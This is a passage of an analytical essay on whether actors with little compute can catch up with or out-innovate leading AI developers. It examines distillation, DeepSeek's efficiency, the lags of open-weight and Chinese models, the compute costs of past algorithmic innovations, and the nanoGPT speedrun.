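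There is little evidence on how much distillation saves when training for general ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so it cut the text needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. These examples show savings in data and parameters respectively, and neither converts easily into compute. Ho tentatively concludes that the saving could be several-fold.

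Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The follower doesn't need much hardware to generate the data either. In a paper on distillation by foreign developers, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, June 2026) points out that the American company's machines generate it, which frees the follower's own chips for other uses. Other followers can then distil from the first follower's model.

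Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, its 32-billion-parameter student 62.1%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8%. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Leaders can also withhold their best models. Followers still need their own trial-and-error training to reason well across many kinds of task.

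Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute "probably can't fully make up" the difference, though another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that. If, for example, distillation divided the compute a follower needs by four, a tenfold gap would shrink to an effective gap of 2.5×, and the delay at 3× a year would fall from 2.1 years to about 10 months.

Some people think even this gives distillation too much credit. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that a frontier model's outputs are an excellent start for training a model to reason, but denies that they are the main reason for Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, thinks that distillation can produce very large gains in a particular area, but that the campaigns Anthropic described had a mixed impact.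 Nobody in this debate has inside knowledge of the Chinese laboratories, so a factor of four is only a reasonable guess.

### What the DeepSeek comparisons leave out

People who think a shortage of compute needn't hold a developer back often cite DeepSeek. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s to train V3, while Meta's model took 30.84 million on H100s. The paper treats the ratio of about 11 as a rough compute-equivalent gain but warns that other things differed too.

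The difference in chips doesn't explain the result. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100 but slower memory and slower connections to other chips, so if anything the comparison understates DeepSeek's efficiency.

The choice of comparison model matters more. Llama 3.1 405B may have been unusually wasteful, as a reader of Scher's post suspected. If so, a company could look very efficient next to it without being far ahead of the best methods of the time.

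Much of the gap probably comes from DeepSeek's choice of a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. DeepSeek's model has about 37 billion active at a time, while Llama uses all 405 billion, a ratio that is also about 11. Only the active parameters add to the training compute, so if the two companies used similar amounts of text, this design alone would account for nearly the whole difference. The drawback is that the hardware still has to store and connect all the inactive parameters. Sanderson and colleagues regard a saving of about 7×, from an earlier comparison that held compute equal, as a more reliable estimate of the design's benefit.

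The hours also leave out most of the cost of developing a model. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, V3's training cost roughly $4 million to $8 million. If DeepSeek divides its spending like the three companies they studied, its full research bill would be four to ten times higher. A newcomer with $8 million therefore couldn't have done what DeepSeek did. Meta had research costs too, so we can't tell from this whether the true ratio is above or below 11.

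DeepSeek built the reasoning model R1 on V3 and released it in January 2025. Ho gives Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the additional training took little compute. The tenfold ratio between these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of a few.

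The timing fits the formula less well. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and R1 followed about four months later. A tenfold improvement in methods in four months would be a thousandfold a year, far above any of the usual estimates. A better explanation is that DeepSeek already had an efficient base model and was missing one technique, which was easy to add once OpenAI had shown that it worked. R1 took only about a fifth more compute than V3, and Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique in about two weeks.

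The formula can therefore greatly overestimate the lag when a follower lacks only one idea that takes little compute to find and has enough compute to use it. The actual lag was probably longer than four months, though, because OpenAI likely finished o1 some time before announcing it. An analysis of the models' favourite phrases hints that DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of American models, but Ho isn't sure how much weight that analysis deserves. If DeepSeek did, some of the compute behind its results was not its own.

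### How far behind followers are now

Published lags nearly always measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability, which is what people usually want to know but requires a forecast. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of benchmarks, matching a version of GPT that was 3.4 months older. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and we can't infer from the 3.4-month lag when Z.ai will reach that score.

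Most recent measurements concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each day from January to May 2026, Edwards and Emberson identified the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months. This standard is generous, because an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of resampled comparisons. When they required the open model to have a higher central score, the lag was six months.

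*Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests on an earlier model and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten. Separately, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

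| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight models, general ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Open-weight models, cyber, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |

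The true lag on general ability is probably longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't practise on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results may slightly exaggerate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside companies that may serve them badly. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so public comparisons can't include them.

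Scores don't measure the gap in time, so even a small difference could represent months of work. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a similar claim by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat all but the newest American models on one index in July. But a backward-looking lag is always shortest on the day a follower releases a model, and it grows until the next release. The October cyber result came three months after Kimi K3 and still showed a gap of half a year.

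CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found in its tests that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

All these lags are for actors who can learn from a leader. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American ones. The estimate relies on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and the think tank estimates that distillation shortens it by 6.5 months.

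We can check these numbers with the formula. With fixed budgets and methods that improve by 3× a year, a 16× compute gap would mean a delay of two and a half years. For the delay to be 13 months, methods and compute together would have to grow by about 13× a year. That is close to the 12× we get by multiplying 3× for methods by the 4× yearly growth of the largest training runs. If distillation wins back half the delay, it has the same effect as dividing the gap by its square root, so it would be worth a factor of about four. That fits Ho's "several-fold", but the agreement is weak evidence because both estimates rely on DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

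The ChinaTalk writer suspects that following gives an actor an advantage of somewhat more than 6.5 months, because followers can also buy training data and practice environments for less once the products are a few months old, hear about techniques from other researchers, or steal secrets. The writer would add about two months to the American lead to account for models that companies use internally before releasing them.

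The next year or so may show who is right about distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If those measures hold and distillation shortens the Chinese lag by about six months, the lag should grow towards a year. If Beren is right, it should barely change. Coding will be a poor test, because customers can still see a model's edits and test runs when its reasoning is hidden.

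## Judging whether a breakthrough can come from little compute

An actor with little compute can often copy a leader within months, but achieving something first is harder. It involves three jobs, which people usually combine when they picture a couple of hackers in a garage. Somebody has to have an idea and get it working on a small model, somebody has to show that it still helps on a large model, because some ideas stop helping, and somebody has to train the powerful system. Different people can do these jobs, and the last can take more than a million times as much compute as the first.

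### What published innovations have cost

The best evidence on how much compute new ideas require comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two well-documented open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, or in their earlier versions. Barnett chose methods that the developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers had cited them.

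For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate total operations and hardware capacity. Total operations is the sum of the FLOP for every model the researchers reported training, including ablations (runs that leave out one part to see what it contributes). Hardware capacity is the combined speed of the chips. Some researchers supplied missing numbers privately, but gaps remain.

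The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. A single H100, a much newer chip, could do the same work in 11 hours at full speed, or perhaps a day in practice. Some innovations needed even less compute. AdamW, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into common pieces, took 9 × 10¹⁸. Both came from academic groups, as did five others on the list.

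Nine of the 36 innovations, a quarter, took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these do the same calculation as before but faster, or spread it over more chips. Since the answer is mathematically identical, researchers don't have to train a whole model to check it, but they do need the chips. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among many GPUs, took almost no operations, but its inventors tested it on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Another method in this group used the equivalent of nearly 480 H100s.

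Among the other 27 innovations, the number of operations used grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14× a year. The computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were spending more as well as getting better chips. If these trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects the median innovation to take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s.

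Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under a compute cap. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that such caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### Which half fits under the cap

A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed 18 of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, mostly the older ones and none of the eight from 2024. Of those eight, the one that used the least compute took 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The median was about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take eight H100s six months at full speed. The hardware result doesn't cover 2024, because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 innovations, the latest from November 2023.

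The two caps also allow different innovations, because many that take few operations need many chips. Only ten to twelve of the 36 would have fit under both 10²¹ FLOP and eight H100s. Someone working in a garage faces both limits, so a third is a better estimate for them than half.

A team under a monthly cap on operations can partly make up for it by spreading its experiments over a longer period. Barnett's example is a cap of 10²¹ FLOP a month. Over a year, a team could have used 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, enough for 25 of the 36 innovations, but still for only one of those from 2024.

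Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments that never reached a paper. This has only a limited effect on the cap result, because the totals range over several orders of magnitude. If every project had used ten times the operations it reported, a cap of 10²¹ would have allowed 14 innovations instead of 18. But the failures matter a lot to a small team that doesn't yet know which idea will work, because it also needs compute to try the ideas that fail. Each total also leaves out the earlier research that the innovation builds on.

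However, the figures show what researchers used when compute was fairly plentiful, and they might have managed with less. Barnett thinks it plausible that strict caps would push researchers towards smaller experiments and towards methods that suit smaller models.

The list mostly omits later validation. One exception is fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply a missing passage. The original paper used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek's later check used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. This is only one case, and validation at a larger scale could take much more compute than the first experiments.

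The catalogue omits innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret, which may have taken larger experiments. It also leaves out post-training, including the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) behind reasoning models. Post-training used to take far less compute than pre-training, so finding its innovations may have taken less too, but developers now use much more compute for it.

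A bigger problem for judging breakthroughs is that Barnett counts every innovation equally, so a small efficiency gain counts as much as the Transformer. If a few innovations produced most of the benefit, the important question is whether a small actor could have found and used those.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the benefit came from very few changes, and that those changes help large models more. Their main experiment, which Epoch AI reported, compared Transformers with LSTMs. They trained models of each kind with roughly 2 million to 30 million parameters on the same web text, and tuned each design separately.

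They then fitted a curve to each design's loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. They took 1.9 as the lowest loss any model could reach on this text, and C is training compute in FLOP:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. An LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so it becomes about 2.4 times as large when C increases tenfold.

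In the revised measurements, the advantage is 29× for Transformers trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, slightly above the earlier 26×. Extending the curves to the compute that leading models used in 2017 gives an advantage of 77×.

The other large change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that developers should increase the two in equal proportion. The recommendations work about equally well at moderate scales, but the newer one's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to it gives a 3.7× gain for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the amount of compute they use for 2023.

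At that scale, they estimate that all the changes they considered made training about 3,360 times more efficient than with an LSTM. Moving to the Transformer contributed 352×, switching to Chinchilla's recommendation 3.7×, and everything else about 2.6×. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives the two large changes 88%.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from a decade of research might be only 20×. Moore's law gives about 32× over the same period, so someone who kept training tiny models may have gained less from research than from cheaper chips.

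Smaller improvements added less than expected. Based on tests of each change alone, four changes made to the Transformer after 2017 should have given a combined gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. Multiplying the gains from several small experiments will therefore probably overstate the combined gain.

The total of 3,360× is very uncertain because it is based on experiments with less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter up or down, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They also point out that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and that a similar effort might have improved the LSTM.

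The study may still underestimate how much scale matters, because it treats the gain from mixture of experts as a constant 2×. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one estimate of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another of 20× at 10²⁰. The estimates differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

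Better data, rather than better methods, could explain fast progress. Epoch AI notes that models kept improving over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew, which is easier to explain by data than by methods that need more scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the effects of data and methods separately by training models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scoring them on easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and newer data reduced it by a factor of 12.

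This is encouraging for small actors, because almost anyone can get 10¹⁹ FLOP and the effect of the data improvements was clear. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text. Forethought cites a paper finding that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. A small actor could therefore make a real discovery about small models that doesn't help large ones.

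Patel and Han also think newer recipes mainly helped by making large amounts of compute usable. Training can become unstable or run out of memory as models grow, and much of the research went into preventing that. Small experiments can't show this benefit because they don't run into those problems.

### Sorting innovations by how much compute they need

Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort innovations into two classes. A compute-independent innovation gives similar gains at low and high compute. A compute-dependent one helps little or not at all at low compute, or even does harm, but helps a lot at high compute. They classified the Transformer, mixture of experts and two changes to attention (the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the others) as compute-dependent.

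They tested some of these innovations on two small versions of GPT-2, using nanoGPT. Each unmodified model trained for 50,000 steps. They counted how many steps a modified model took to reach the same loss and divided 50,000 by that number. If a modified model never reached that loss, they compared how many steps each model took to reach the modified model's best loss.

| Innovation | Class | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
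|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The combined gain of about 3.5× shows that somebody with very little compute can still benefit from better methods. But the gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is some evidence against the claim that these methods work equally well at any scale.

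The results for the compute-dependent class are weaker. Both innovations did less harm in the larger model, but the experiment never reached a scale where either one helped.

Multi-query attention was also a strange choice, because its purpose is to make models more efficient to run. In the original tests it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while training speed barely changed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that it made long inputs practical but lowered quality somewhat, and that later versions recovered most of the lost quality. A test of training loss measures the drop in quality but not the faster generation or the ability to handle long inputs.

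### Whether small experiments can find large gains

A method discovered at small scale can still work best at large scale. Much of the disagreement about whether someone with little compute could make a breakthrough comes from confusing the scale at which a method is discovered with the scale at which it works best.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay about the nanoGPT study he co-wrote, Josephson (2025) claimed that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute "to develop and validate". Critics replied that the study's main examples contradict this. Researchers first tested the Transformer, mixture of experts for language models and multi-query attention with only around 10¹⁹ FLOP each, millions of times less than a frontier training run uses now. On this view, the important question is whether researchers can use small experiments to predict which methods will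 work at large scale. They can do this even when a method's gains grow with scale, provided the gains grow predictably.

The critics are right that the Transformer's advantage was noticeable without a very large model. Sanderson and colleagues themselves estimate the Transformer's gain at 20× to 50× from the original 2017 results, in which a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP beat a rival trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. They also concede that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent innovations in smaller experiments.

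Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would make such innovations harder to discover, but their study supports the critics too. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, a chip from 2017, and that was enough to show that the Transformer's curve is steeper. A small team could have done the same at the time, but it would have had to pick the Transformer out of many candidates, and it couldn't have told whether the eventual gain would be 500× or 30,000×.

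Kaplan's recommendation shows how extrapolation can go wrong. It came from models that were too small, and the Chinchilla study that corrected it used about 10²³ FLOP. But later researchers traced part of the error to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and scheduled the learning-rate warmup, mistakes that a more careful small experiment might have avoided. Extrapolation has also worked well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs that used a thousandth of its compute or less, but it already had the training recipe and only needed to predict the results at a larger scale.

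The critics' examples are also subject to a selection effect. Very large gains are the easiest to see in a small experiment, so the most famous innovations should appear to have needed little compute to discover. Smaller gains, or ones that appear only in large models, would be easier to miss. Forethought argues that more compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to recognise, because their advantage becomes large enough to see even in a clumsy implementation. An actor with little compute has to rely more on judgement.

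Josephson's essay answers a similar objection from Tom Davidson, who argued that researchers could extrapolate from small experiments and that progress hadn't slowed even though few runs were at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Barnett's figures fit this well. The median innovation from 2024 took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is what a hundred H100s do in two weeks at full speed. That is far more than most people working in a garage could run, but well under 1% of a frontier training run.

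The critics have shown that people have more than once discovered a major breakthrough with almost no compute. The other side has good evidence that large developers get most of the benefit, and weaker evidence that finding new methods now takes mid-sized experiments. Neither side has counted how many ideas look good in a small model and then fail in a large one. A small laboratory could trust its own experiments if only one in ten of these ideas failed, but if nine in ten did, its results would have little value until somebody with more compute had checked them.

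### Following mixture of experts from idea to system

Developing mixture of experts involved all three jobs, and the compute used for each is roughly known. The basic idea dates from 1991. The 2017 experiments that applied it to language models used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, by one estimate.

In January 2024, DeepSeek published its own version, which used many small experts. According to Sanderson and colleagues, its 16-billion-parameter model matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute. Barnett estimates that the experiments in DeepSeek's paper used 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek then used the design in V3, whose final training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

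| Job | Compute (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| First tests in language models, 2017 | about 10¹⁹ | 20 minutes |
| DeepSeek's published experiments, 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 6 months |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 13 years |
| Training GPT-5 (speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 260 years |

Real training runs might reach 40% of full speed, so each of these jobs would take two and a half times as long. Renting more chips helps with the middle job, DeepSeek's experiments. At that speed they would take about 83,000 GPU-hours, or $125,000 to $250,000 at $1.50 to $3 an hour. A small company could pay that, although it would also have to pay for the experiments that failed.

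To match GPT-5 themselves, the people in the garage would need a method about 650 times more efficient than the one OpenAI used, because eight H100s at 40% of full speed do about 10²³ FLOP in a year. For comparison, the Transformer was about 77 times more efficient than the LSTM at the compute of its day. The new method would also have to deliver its full gain at a comparatively small scale, and the team would have to get the training run right the first time, because the run would take the whole year.

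A start-up that rented 1,000 H100s for a year would pay about $13 million to $26 million and would need only about a fivefold gain. That is still a lot to find before anyone else does, but researchers have got more from a single new design. A start-up like this could much more plausibly make the next breakthrough and build it than two people in a garage could.

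## Estimating how many easy improvements research has missed

If researchers have missed easy improvements, a start-up with 1,000 GPUs has a fair chance of finding one before the leading developers do. Nobody can count undiscovered improvements, so an estimate has to rest on how hard researchers have looked and how much work their latest discoveries took.

### Effort and variety

Optimisation pressure is the effort a field has put into looking for better methods, multiplied by the variety of that effort. Variety has no agreed unit, so the multiplication is only illustrative, but it correctly implies that a thousand more researchers add little if they all try what the first thousand tried.

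A large field can easily leave a direction untried, because researchers read the same papers, use the same chips and start from the same recipe. If people have tuned that recipe for years, an untuned replacement will usually lose to it, even if the replacement would have won with equal tuning. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes an example of this problem. djdumpling and two classmates at Yale tried a couple of dozen changes to the training recipe of a small language model, and found that the recipe was close to the best possible in almost every direction that earlier contributors had explored. Several of their attempts had bugs at first, which made it hard to tell a bad idea from a bad implementation, and a team that gave up at that point would have recorded a failure for an idea it never really tested.

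### What the next idea costs

Growth economists describe research with an idea-production equation. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, applies a version by the economist Charles Jones to AI research:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of the methods found so far. R is the research input, which for AI means researchers and the compute for their experiments. β measures how much harder the next improvement gets as A rises. If β is 0, the same research input produces the same percentage gain every year. If β is 1, doubling the efficiency of methods doubles the research needed for the next 1% improvement. When people say that ideas get harder to find, they mean that β is above 0.

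β only describes the general trend, though. It can be high in a field that has still missed something easy, and no estimate of β can rule that out.

### What failed searches tell us

The numbers in this illustration are made up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an easy method exists and that, if it does, each independent team that looks has a 10% chance of finding it. After n teams have looked and failed, the probability that the method exists is:

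0.5 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.5)

After 5 failures this is about 37%, so a short search hardly settles anything. After 50 it is about 0.5%.

This result depends heavily on the teams being independent. If the 50 teams form five groups of ten, and everyone in a group looks in the same places, they count as five searches and the answer goes back to 37%. Another way to model this is to suppose a 20% chance that the whole field shares an assumption that hides the method from everyone. The table compares this with the original case, and with a method that each team has only a 1% chance of finding.

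| Teams that looked and failed | 10% chance each, independent | 1% chance each, independent | 10% chance each, possible shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 37% | 49% | 40% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 38% | 17% |
| 500 | almost 0 | 0.7% | 17% |

If the teams might share a blind spot, the probability never falls below about 17%, however many of them try and fail. A failed attempt by one outsider who doesn't share their assumption would lower it from 17% to 15.5%, which is a bigger change than failures by another 450 insiders would make.

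Applying this to a real claim requires knowing how many people looked for an improvement and failed to find one, and people rarely publish failed searches. Anyone who claims that "thousands of researchers would have found it by now" should therefore give some reason to think those researchers were looking for that kind of improvement, and in different ways.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of a long search is the nanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model (about 124 million parameters) as fast as possible. The main track fixes the hardware (eight H100s), the training text (a public collection called FineWeb) and the target, a loss of 3.28 on text the model hasn't seen. Contributors can change almost everything else, and each new record comes with its code.

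| Date | Training time | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15× |
| July 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15× |
| Three months later | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19× |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31× |
| May 2026 (djdumpling's claim) | 81.2 seconds | 33× |
| June 2026 (claim for an AI system) | 77.5 seconds | 35× |

The June claim comes from the company Recursive Superintelligence, whose system started from a human record of 79.7 seconds. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* gives the new time as 77.5 seconds, and Backlist, a site that collects posts about technology, gives 77.34.

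The flat stretch in early 2025 shows that a plateau doesn't always mean improvements have run out. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists more than a dozen optimisations that contributors had already applied, and a reader of the post admitted they had thought the competition was saturated. The record time has since more than halved.

Most of the gain came from ideas that already existed. In April, METR (2026) used an AI coding tool to help classify the first 77 records by where each idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries produced a speed-up of 6.7×, ideas that contributors had substantially adapted produced 3.0×, and ideas they invented produced 1.6×. Multiplied together, these roughly equal the total speed-up. Simple changes produced much of it. For example, adopting a newly released library for the attention calculation gave a gain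 of about 30% on its own. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

Many easy improvements were available when the speedrun started, but other people had already found most of them, and nobody had yet applied them to this model. This is encouraging for a small team with time to read papers, but it is weaker evidence that undiscovered easy improvements are common.

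In its July study, METR also estimated how much human labour the improvements took. Before about the nineteenth record, each 1% gain cost around $200 of labour. After that it cost about $2,500, or 16 hours. Much of the increase probably came from the switch to original ideas, which took about eight times as much work per 1% gain as borrowed ones. These figures are rough because they rely on interviews with two prolific contributors and on a language model's estimates, which METR scaled up by 58% to match what the contributors remembered. They also leave out the work behind the papers that contributors borrowed from.

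Surprisingly, the time needed for a 1% gain then stopped rising. It stayed at about 16 hours while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so β was about 0 over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The contributors felt that improvements in their tools and intuitions had offset the growing scarcity of good ideas.

Getting under the cap in the earlier example requires a tenfold improvement. At a steady 16 hours per 1%, that would take about 3,700 hours, or two years of one person's work. If β were 1 from now on, it would take about 14,400 hours, or nearly eight years, and cost roughly $2 million. A large company could easily afford either. But these estimates are for training a tiny model faster, and the improvements would be worth much less if they stopped working in larger models.

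### Whether the gains carried over to large models

At least one speedrun improvement has been used to train far larger models. Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, first appeared as the speedrun's third record. Moonshot later used it for Kimi K2, and Z.ai used it for GLM-4.5. Muon is the only contribution that METR classes as a breakthrough.

Other gains have carried over at least to somewhat larger models. Andrej Karpathy, whose code the speedrun started from, has moved many of its improvements into nanochat, his project for training small chatbots cheaply. He says he can now beat GPT-2's score on a set of tests with three hours of training, which costs about $73 (Willison 2026). OpenAI's original training in 2019 cost about $43,000. Cheaper hardware accounts for perhaps a tenfold reduction in cost.

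*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of the researchers behind the study by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that the speedrun's gains are similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model. That is encouraging, but 1.5 billion parameters is still small. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the tricks probably won't scale. According to the post, a few probably work only at one size, such as learning-rate adjustments that suit this exact model. The post also finds no speedrun improvement whose advantage clearly grows with scale as the Transformer's does.

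A competition with a short training run can also reject methods that would help in a long one. djdumpling's team tried several optimisers that keep a slow-moving average of past adjustments. None helped, because they need more than 1,500 steps to warm up and the whole run is shorter than that. The team thought some might still work in a longer run.

### An improvement that anyone could have tested

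The change that did work for djdumpling's team was Zhai's Exclusive Self-Attention, which took about 15 lines of code. A Transformer's attention output for each token includes some of that token's own information, which the model already carries forward by another route. Exclusive Self-Attention subtracts the duplicate.

The team first subtracted all of it in three layers and just missed the target loss. They then extended the subtraction to six layers and let the model learn how much to subtract in each part of each layer. This added only 36 adjustable numbers to the model. The loss improved enough for them to cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps, which lowered the record from 81.8 seconds to 81.2.

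The Transformer dates from 2017, and this correction uses only quantities that every Transformer already calculates. A speedrun-sized test takes less than a fifth of a GPU-hour, which costs about 50 cents at most. So almost anybody could have tried it in the nearly nine years since, including the people who set the first 81 records. djdumpling thinks it was missed because most attempts replace a part of the recipe, and so have to beat something that experts have tuned for months, while an addition only has to improve on the recipe without it.

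Still, the gain was 0.7%. A field can miss many improvements of that size without having missed anything that would matter to a government.

GPT-2 may be an example of a larger oversight. OpenAI seems to have trained it on the same text about ten times, for a total of around 100 billion tokens. Karpathy later matched the largest version on a common-sense test with fewer than 30 billion tokens, about a third as many, by using better text and not repeating it. Researchers could have used a much smaller model to check the effect of repetition. But OpenAI's token count is an estimate, and the newer text may have been closer to the test's subject matter.

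### Whether scarcity would lead to different ideas

One side of the debate about compute limits thinks that researchers who couldn't get more compute would find improvements they now miss. When a company expects twice as much compute for its next model, its researchers look for ways to use the extra compute. If they knew they would have the same amount for years, they would look for ways to do more with it, and might find different improvements. On this view, companies already make the easy savings but put little effort into the harder ones, because they can rely on growth in compute instead.

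The sceptics doubt that companies would leave such gains unused, since better methods are valuable whether or not compute is growing, and AI companies have the money to search for them. If compute were limited, companies could move staff from scaling to methods, but the two jobs need different skills, so the move might not achieve much. Some improvements also become worthwhile only at large scale, and a limit would make those harder to find.

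A partial answer is that researchers' incentives differ from their company's. Somebody whose job is to improve the next model may prefer a likely gain of 2% to an unlikely gain of 1,000%. People who think research has missed many easy improvements point to low-precision arithmetic, which saves compute by storing numbers with fewer digits. Developers moved to it gradually, although small experiments could have shown much earlier how far precision could be reduced. Some of the delay came from hardware that didn't support lower precision, but companies could have asked for chips that did. And a method that saves an enormous amount of compute should take little compute to test.

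That last point also weakens their own case. If a huge saving took little compute to test, a university group or a start-up could find it today without waiting for a limit, because such groups already face the scarcity that is supposed to produce it.

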